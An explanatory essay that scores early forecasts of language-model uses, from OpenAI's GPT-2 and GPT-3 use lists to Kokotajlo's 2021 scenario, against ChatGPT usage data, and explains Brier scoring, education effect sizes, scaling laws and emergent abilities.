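# How early forecasts of language-model uses turned out, from personal tutors to fake news

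## What a forecast of a use claims, and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. These programs now write letters, answer questions, translate, produce computer code and act as tutors. Since 2019, researchers, company leaders and panels of forecasters have publicly predicted how people would soon use them, for good and ill, from a personal tutor for every student to large amounts of machine-written fake news. Enough time has passed to compare many of those forecasts with events. A fair comparison takes some preparation, mostly because a single sentence about a future use often makes several claims, some of which can turn out true and others false.

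### One program, many uses

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that might follow. (Strictly, the model works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. At that point the model can only continue a passage, which has limited use. In post-training, they train it to reply well to requests, for instance by giving it ideal answers to learn from or by rewarding replies that another model grades highly.

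For some years, getting a pre-trained model to do a particular job meant training it again on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without retraining it for each task. GPT-3 received each task as typed text, sometimes with a few worked examples. It translated, answered questions, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic, though it struggled on some of the test sets. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of their conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and that about 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching.

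This generality makes it easy to predict uses but hard to predict them well. A firm that builds a translation program has already decided what the program is for. GPT-3 had no such specific purpose, so anyone who spent an afternoon with it could name a dozen plausible uses.

### What a benchmark measures

Most evidence that a model can do something comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such problems correctly, but the benchmark doesn't test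 whether it can find the mistake in a nine-year-old's work.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a score supports a claim about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles harder numbers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

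### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "every student will soon have an AI tutor" contains at least four claims, one for each step between a model and a change in the world. WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* reports that Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, predicted a revolution in learning along similar lines.

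| Step | The claim | A test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A language model can tutor, at its best and under test conditions | Put the same student mistakes to models and human tutors, and have judges compare the replies |
| Dependable work | It tutors correctly often enough, in ordinary conditions, for people to rely on it | Repeat and reword the same questions, and count the failures |
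| Take-up | Students use it | Check the usage records: how many students, how often, in what way |
| Effect | Students learn more | Compare exam results with those of similar students who lack the tutor |

Researchers have tested the ability claim in roughly the form given in the table. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares replies by expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models to identical prompts about students' mathematical errors, and its title gives the result. The comparison covers single replies, not whole lessons. Skill in a subject also does not reliably carry over to teaching it. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests small language models as tutors for block-based programming, in which beginners snap together ready-made commands. Two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a Qwen model specialised in code scored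 52%. Nearly all the models failed the deeper teaching criteria.

A model can be capable of a task without doing it reliably, and an average score can completely hide the difference. One tutor might explain 90% of topics correctly every time and always get the other 10% wrong. Another might have a 90% chance of being right on any topic on any day. Both would score 90%. A teacher can avoid using the first tutor for the topics it gets wrong, but can't do this with the second, which would get through ten explanations without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9^10, if the errors are independent). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures that detect this kind of difference. It tests 15 models, released over 24 months, as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Accuracy rose over that period, but reliability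 improved only a little.

Take-up depends on students as much as on software. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on the use of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in a two-year school experiment. All the students given access had an AI tutor in a loose sense, and 96% of them tried it at least once. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor ought to be most useful. Any of these figures could be reported as take-up. The students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

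The steps also do not always happen in order. People sent ChatGPT many requests for tutoring before anyone had established that its tutoring was dependable. (The message sample behind the 10% figure excludes users who gave an age under 18, so it is weak evidence about schoolchildren.) People could also take up a use without it having the predicted effect. A student who uses an excellent, dependable tutor to finish homework may learn less than one who struggled through it alone.

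In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan similarly separates a method, the products built on it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation that follows. One reason to keep such steps apart is that a forecast can be unlikely even when each part of it is likely. Someone who gives the ability claim an 80% chance, and each of the three later claims an 80% chance if the ones before it hold, must give the whole forecast only a 41% chance.

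### What makes a forecast checkable

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting studies, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that prominent pundits only appear to make risky predictions. They describe a vivid scenario but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, entrants must assign explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes occurring by set dates.

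The probability has to be a number because people interpret the same words differently. The Wall Street Journal article *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, recounts how American intelligence analysts in 1951 called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA had about 65% in mind, but when he asked his colleagues how they had understood the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

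A forecast with a deadline is still hard to score if its terms are undefined. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat. The bet had a price limit and a deadline, but near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because nobody had defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant". An arbiter had to decide. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines advise splitting a question that fails into narrower ones that pass.

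"Every student will soon have an AI tutor" can't be scored as written, because "soon", "have" and probably "tutor" are too vague. A more precise version might give a 20% probability that, by 31 December 2028, at least half of US public-school students aged 11 to 14 will use an AI tutor on three or more days in a typical school week, according to a survey agreed beforehand. That version would still need a rule for whether pasting homework into a general chatbot counts. It also covers only take-up, so separate questions would be needed on whether AI tutors can teach, whether they do it reliably and what effect they have on students.

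Unlike a forecast, a vision describes a future that the speaker wants others to want, and it can inspire people for decades without having a deadline. A sales promise may have a date, but the seller chooses the measure, stands to make money if people believe the promise, and rarely gives a probability of failure. Visions and sales promises can both be honest, and they are worth examining because they influence what schools and investors do. The fair way to do this is to write down the nearest checkable claim and state that the wording is the checker's. A speaker who never named a year can't have missed it, though readers who took "soon" to mean two or three years have a reasonable complaint.

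A checkable forecast is an overestimate if it predicts more than happens, or predicts it too soon, and an underestimate if it predicts too little or too late. These terms apply to both harms and benefits. If someone predicted that half of all students would use AI tutors by a certain date and only a tenth did, that would be an overestimate, as would a prediction of a thousand fake news sites when there were fifty. Someone can also underestimate how soon a model will be capable of a use and overestimate the effects of that same use.

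### Scoring with the Brier score

With a probability and an outcome in hand, the scoring takes one line. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not":

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information.

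Here are two invented forecasters and the four tutor claims, with invented outcomes.

| Claim | Outcome | Enthusiast | Score | Doubter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Dependable work | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Take-up | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Effect | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.295 | | 0.0925 |

The enthusiast called two of the four correctly, with confidence, and still did worse than someone who answered 50% throughout.

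The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. It is easy to see that this one does the job. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

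and the only part under their control, the last term, vanishes when p equals q. With a true belief of 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Retreating to 50% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

Published scores can't always be compared directly, because some use a different scale. Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the figures used here. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's winning team in a US intelligence-research tournament, was scored on his scale, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A score also means little without a baseline. Brier's ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

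A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. When a prediction market gave 75% to the Supreme Court striking down Obamacare and the court upheld the law, a New York Times journalist called the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner object that the forecast had left a 25% chance of the law being upheld. The 0.81 in the example above also comes from a single outcome. If a forecaster gives 10% to ten different events and one of them happens, the average score is 0.09 and the forecaster was right about the odds. Famous predictions about AI are hard to judge this way because most of the people who made them left only a few, and seldom with numbers.

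### Measuring an effect

Usage records can show whether a forecast of take-up was right. Testing a forecast that students will learn more requires a comparison with what they would have learned otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing students who choose to use an AI tutor with those who don't is mostly useless, because keen students are more likely to choose it and would probably have done better anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning students to the tutor or to a comparison group by chance. Motivation, family help and earlier marks then even out on average, so if the groups are large enough, a later gap between them is good evidence of the tutor's effect.

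Trials use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the difference between the two groups' average scores into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the tutored group averages 510 points, the comparison group averages 500 and the SD is 100, the effect size is 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that effect moves a student from the middle of the class, the 50th percentile, to about the 54th.

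An older rule of thumb, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, calls an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these labels mislead in education, where most programmes tested in the field have much smaller effects. The median effect across almost 750 randomized trials was 0.1 SD, and 0.47 SD was enough to reach the top tenth, according to a summary of his results in the Center for Global Development's *We Need Interventions that Improve Student Learning*. Kraft proposes calling any effect of 0.20 SD or more large. Intensive human tutoring built into the school day in Chicago raised mathematics scores by 0.23 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 59th percentile. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects in randomized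 trials of education programmes were below 0.05 SD.

The choice of test can affect the measured result as much as the programme does. Kraft reports that effects on tests researchers design around their own lessons are often two to four times as large as effects on broad standardized tests. Programmes for fewer than 100 students also show effects about eight times as large as those for more than 2,000. A forecast that AI tutors "will raise attainment" therefore needs to specify the test and the scale as well as the date.

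In trials of AI tutors, experimenters usually assign access to the tutor but cannot make students use it. If a tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD among students who work with it, and a third of those with access do, the average effect across everyone with access is 0.10 SD. A result near zero could mean that the tutor taught students nothing or that hardly any of them used it, and researchers need usage records to tell which.

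## The uses predicted in 2019 to 2021 and what became of them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*, which named four good things that people might build with such systems: writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, unsupervised translation between languages, and better speech recognition. It also listed misuses, such as fake news. Fifteen months later *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and listed these beneficial uses: code and writing auto-completion, grammar help, game narrative, better answers from search engines, and question answering.

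Neither list is a forecast in the strict sense. OpenAI called its four uses "near-term" but gave no dates, user numbers or probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Readers can still check whether each use arrived, when, and whether language models were the reason.

### The four uses in the GPT-2 announcement

GPT-2 could write a coherent page, but OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water.

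Writing help, the first use on OpenAI's list, was a fairly safe prediction, since people were using GPT-2 for it within months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists grammar help, autocompletion for prose, poetry, and Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub.

By 2022 models could contribute whole sentences to a piece of writing. *CoAuthor* (2022) reports on 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers wrote stories and arguments with suggestions from GPT-3. The model's sentences had fewer spelling and grammar errors than the writers' own, and its suggestions gave the writers new ideas that influenced what they wrote next. This is decent evidence of the model's ability, although good prose requires much more than correct spelling.

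Language models became widely used as writing assistants with ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing accounted for about 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages by mid-2025. In roughly two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, summarize or translate text they had supplied. "Assistant" was therefore a good word for the use, though GPT-2 could do little of this. It could continue a draft, but users couldn't simply ask it to shorten one, a kind of request that post-training later made routine.

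Dialogue agents grew far more than their place on the list suggested. Chatbots were already a modest business. In 2021 the Chinese market had about 10 million active users and was worth $420 million a year, according to figures the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo added to *What 2026 looks like* (2021), his imagined history of the next five years. Language models were not yet very good at conversation. On CoQA, a benchmark of linked questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best specialized systems. GPT-3 reached 85 in 2020.

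OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", and more than a million people had registered by 5 December. Chatterji and colleagues report more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and 700 million by July 2025. These figures count accounts, so the number of people is somewhat lower. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) gives a figure of more than 1 billion people, but not how often they use it. The 2019 list put dialogue agents alongside speech recognition without predicting how widely either would be used, and I doubt any reader in 2019 would have guessed the difference.

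Unsupervised translation systems learn without the pairs of matching sentences in two languages that translation programs usually learn from. This would help most with languages that have few translated texts. GPT-2 learned some translation from ordinary web pages, though OpenAI acknowledged that it was worse than specialized systems. GPT-3 did much better when a user typed in a few examples. Translation is now the third most common of the five kinds of writing request in the ChatGPT data, behind editing and personal writing.

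The use arrived, then, but "unsupervised" is only partly right. Web text contains plenty of accidental lessons in translation, such as a foreign phrase with its meaning beside it, and OpenAI itself credited GPT-2's range of skills to "naturally occurring demonstrations" in its training data. Post-training on ideal answers takes later chatbots further still from the strict meaning. People may also need less translation than the list implied. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. A Kazakh speaker who can put a question in Kazakh has no need to translate it first. (The figures cover use, and the answers in Kazakh could still be worse.)

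Speech recognition improved too, but mostly because models were trained on audio. OpenAI didn't explain why a text model would help. The likely argument is that a recognizer must choose between phrases that sound alike, and a language model can estimate which one a person is more likely to have said. That helps a little, but GPT-2 was trained only on text. OpenAI's own recognizer, Whisper, which it released in September 2022, learned from about 680,000 hours of recorded speech with matching transcripts. Whisper does have some things in common with GPT-2. Both are transformers, a type of neural network, and both produce text one token at a time. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever worked on both. Most of the models behind ChatGPT can now process audio as well, after being trained on it.

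### The uses in the GPT-3 paper

People were already using GPT-2 for two of the five items on the 2020 list, auto-completion and grammar help. Grammar help remains a common use. TechSpot reports that editing or critiquing a user's text made up 10.6% of ChatGPT use in the 2025 data, compared with 8% for personal writing such as emails.

The prediction that language models would auto-complete code turned out to be too modest. Early results were mixed. In a test described in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022), researchers judged 38 of 80 generated programs to be of good quality. A programmer could use such a tool to finish a line or draft a function, and then check the result. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex now take on whole tasks.

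ChatGPT's records are a poor guide to how much people use these agents. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages in the year to June 2025, and the wider category of technical help fell from 12% to about 5% between July 2024 and July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to code editors and autonomous agents, which their sample leaves out. They also cite a figure of 33% for programming's share of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's rival model. OpenAI also said in its update for the first quarter of 2026 that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

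The GPT-3 researchers expected language models to improve search engines' answers. That has happened, for instance in the machine-written summaries that Google began placing above its results in 2024. The researchers did not mention that people might use a language model instead of a search engine. Messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues call this use a very close substitute for web search. ChatGPT's ability to look things up on the web helped a great deal, since GPT-3 could draw only on what it had absorbed in training.

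Question answering is such a broad use that the prediction was very likely to come true. Without looking anything up, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, when given only instructions, and 71.2% when also shown examples. That was impressive in 2020, but a model that got more than a quarter of the answers wrong was too unreliable to use as a reference. People now ask ChatGPT questions on an enormous scale, and requests for information or advice make up 49% of messages.

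Game narrative is the weakest item on the list. *GPT for Games* (2024), a review of work from 2020 to 2023, includes studies of interactive stories, a text adventure that the player writes jointly with a model, and a helper for people who run tabletop role-playing games. But games and role play accounted for 0.4% of ChatGPT users' messages, or about 10 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025, and fiction was the least common kind of writing request. The 0.4% figure doesn't measure how much studios use models to write dialogue for their games, so it doesn't rule out a major use, but it gives no sign of one.

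### What people use ChatGPT for, and what the lists left out

The ChatGPT records allow the reverse comparison, starting with what people use ChatGPT for and checking whether those uses were on the lists.

| Type of message | July 2024 | July 2025 | On either list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance: how-to advice, tutoring, health, ideas | 29% | 29% | Not by name |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% | Yes |
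| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | Yes, as search and question answering |
| Technical help: code, mathematics, data | 12% | 5% | Code only |
| Multimedia: making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% | No |

The total number of messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so writing requests more than tripled and requests for technical help roughly doubled even though their shares fell. Most of the growth came from non-work messages, which rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

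The broad pattern seems to have lasted. In August 2026 OpenAI still named practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses, with multimedia the fastest-growing at 7.8%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only individual accounts and excludes Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and software, not people, sorted the messages into categories.

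The largest omission from the lists is personal advice. Someone who wants a training plan that allows for a bad knee is asking a question, so a generous judge could file the request under question answering. But that label gives no hint that people would bring a chatbot their diets, their budgets and their health. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did predict in 2021 that programs would give medical advice.)

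Education is also missing from both lists, although tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of all messages. *A Survey on GPT-3* does mention an early attempt to have the model write school lesson plans, some of which contained errors. It is much harder to tell how much of today's use is students getting a chatbot to do their homework. A student who wants to understand a quadratic equation may send nearly the same message as one who wants only the answer, and a request for a finished essay could count as writing rather than education. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults who gave their age, which is at least consistent with a lot of coursework.

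Estimates of how often people use language models for companionship conflict. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. They contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected and labelled online posts and articles by hand, and people are probably more likely to post about an attachment to a chatbot than about routine office work. The 1.9% figure is better evidence about ChatGPT, but it leaves out apps built specifically for companionship. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, it still amounts to about 50 million messages a day.

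One reason the lists were incomplete is that users discover many uses themselves. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had signed up in earlier periods sent more messages as time went on, which they attribute partly to better models and partly to users slowly finding new uses for existing ones. OpenAI's June 2026 data fit that account: six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because a running total of kinds of task tried can only go up.

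### Kokotajlo's five-year history

Kokotajlo's essay of August 2021 is much easier to check than either list because it is organized by year. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and went on this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities, and he said he fully expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

He anticipated several of the uses that the lists left out. He predicted that in 2022 companies would train their models further to work as chatbots, which people would find fun but shallow. He expected that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, many would treat them as friends, and assistants would finally be able to carry out useful tasks such as ordering toothpaste. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what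 the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can learn to produce it and so become a chatbot. The chatbot can then write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and after that several models can check and direct one another. He called such arrangements "bureaucracies"; developers now call them agent frameworks. He thought he had been lucky to get the years so nearly right.

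*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Just over half the predictions were right. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on those for the year before.

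That is a strong record, but the grading is rough. One person spent about an hour on it, relying mostly on intuition. Some of the items, such as "the hype is building", are too vague for the clairvoyance test. Eli Lifland, who looked over some of the scores, co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario. The 2025 evaluation counts the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive successes, but Collier points out that companies did train some bigger ones. People also went back to this essay because so much of it had come true, while stories from 2021 that went wrong have attracted less attention.

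Kokotajlo often underestimated how quickly AI would improve and how quickly people would take it up. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but the program Cicero came close in 2022. He told Collier that it did so only when its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. He also predicted that chatbot growth would slow in 2024 because most of the likely users would already have signed up. ChatGPT's weekly users instead roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, to almost 350 million, so one product had reached the "hundreds of millions" of users he predicted about two years ahead of his forecast.

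Kokotajlo expected changes that depended on factories or institutions to come sooner than they did. He thought new chip plants would ease the shortage in 2024. The 2025 evaluation found seven new plants between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into rival political territories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the propaganda among his few misses. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about it, though he remains very unsure how much goes unseen.

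Like the GPT-3 researchers, he was wrong about games. He imagined assistants that would learn by playing games and then play them with their users, but developers instead trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research. Playing a video game means processing a constant stream of images, which is expensive, and he now thinks the extra revenue would have been small. The idea was technically plausible, but he told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side.

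Kokotajlo has also overestimated the pace of progress. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and made many more numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organization he founded, finds that progress on the measures it forecast has run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

In the table below, no prediction gets further than take-up, which usage records can show without showing dependable work or an effect.

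| Prediction | Made | Outcome | Over- or underestimate | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | Feb 2019 | A leading use of ChatGPT, mostly for changing existing text | Neither | Take-up |
| More capable dialogue agents | Feb 2019 | ChatGPT from 2022; more than 1 billion users by August 2026 | No scale given | Take-up |
| Unsupervised translation | Feb 2019 | A common request, though the training is not strictly unsupervised | Neither on the use; partly wrong on the method | Take-up |
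| Better speech recognition | Feb 2019 | Arrived mainly through training on audio | Overestimate of what text models would contribute | Ability, by another route |
| Code completion | May 2020 | Completion, then agents that take on whole tasks | Underestimate | Take-up |
| Grammar help | May 2020 | Editing and critique about a tenth of ChatGPT use | Neither | Take-up |
| Game narrative | May 2020 | Many prototypes, little sign of wide use | Overestimate so far | Ability |
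| Better search-engine answers | May 2020 | Arrived, and chatbots also replaced some searches | Underestimate | Take-up |
| Question answering | May 2020 | About half of messages ask for information or advice | Too broad to miss | Take-up |
| Expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 | Aug 2021 | Largely achieved in 2022 | Underestimate | Ability |
| Chatbot growth slows in 2024 | Aug 2021 | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled | Underestimate | Take-up |
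| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 | Aug 2021 | ChatGPT alone had almost 350 million by late 2024 | Underestimate | Take-up |
| Useful AI assistants in 2026 | Aug 2021 | Arrived roughly on time, in the view of Kokotajlo and Collier | Neither | Take-up |
| Assistants that play video games with users in 2026 | Aug 2021 | Did not become a major product | Overestimate | Ability |
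| Widespread AI propaganda from 2024 | Aug 2021 | Less than he expected, as far as anyone can tell | Overestimate, probably | Take-up, on an unknown scale |

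## What model size could and could not predict

The lists of uses that came with GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no quantitative basis. In January 2020, between the two releases, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published a formula for how much a language model would improve as it grew. The formula was good enough to guide very large investments, but it covered only the model's error in predicting text, and nobody could reliably tell from that error what the model could do.

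### A formula for error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and measured each one's loss. To calculate the loss, take some text the model has not seen and find the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. As long as data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed a simple curve:

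$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The researchers fitted the constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10¹³, and the exponent α_N, about 0.076, to their results. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling its size cuts the loss by only 5%.

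The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and about 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. This drop in loss raises the typical probability of the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) from 10% to 20%. A forecaster in early 2020 could therefore say with some confidence that a model a hundred times larger would predict text much better, but could not tell from the formula whether it would be able to add numbers.

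Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the curve, and they calculated that it must break down at or before roughly a trillion parameters, a figure they thought could be off by a factor of ten. They also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide large changes in ability, much as economic growth figures don't show which technologies are behind the growth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, still treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, not universal theorems.

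### The 2022 correction

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation.

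"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributed its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the weights. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so their measurements from partway through a run understated how well a shorter run would have done with its own schedule. Many of their models were also very small.

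Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, against Gopher's 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher, and it also beat GPT-3, which was two and a half times its size. One of their formulas for the loss includes the amount of training text, D:

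$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training text is finite. A, B, α and β are fitted numbers.

The correction left the general forecast of improvement intact, but it showed that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality unless the amount of training text is also known. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that smaller models are also cheaper to run, which gave developers a second reason to stop favouring size.

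### How a smooth curve hides a jump

If an answer needs ten correct steps, the chance of getting them all right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power, as with the unreliable tutor's ten explanations.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct out of ten | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

The middle column shows steady progress throughout, but the last column alone would suggest that the model could hardly do the task until late on and then learned it quickly.

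*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-3's record on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but specific skills can appear abruptly. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it.

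Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can extrapolate results only on tasks that somebody has thought to test. For example, the makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role play, and players found that they could steer it to any subject.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples and concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

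Even GPT-3's developers underestimated what more scale would do on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and about eight times GPT-3's training computation, beat chance.

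Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. They scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly under exact matching, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when they counted how many tokens needed correcting. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the small models were above chance.

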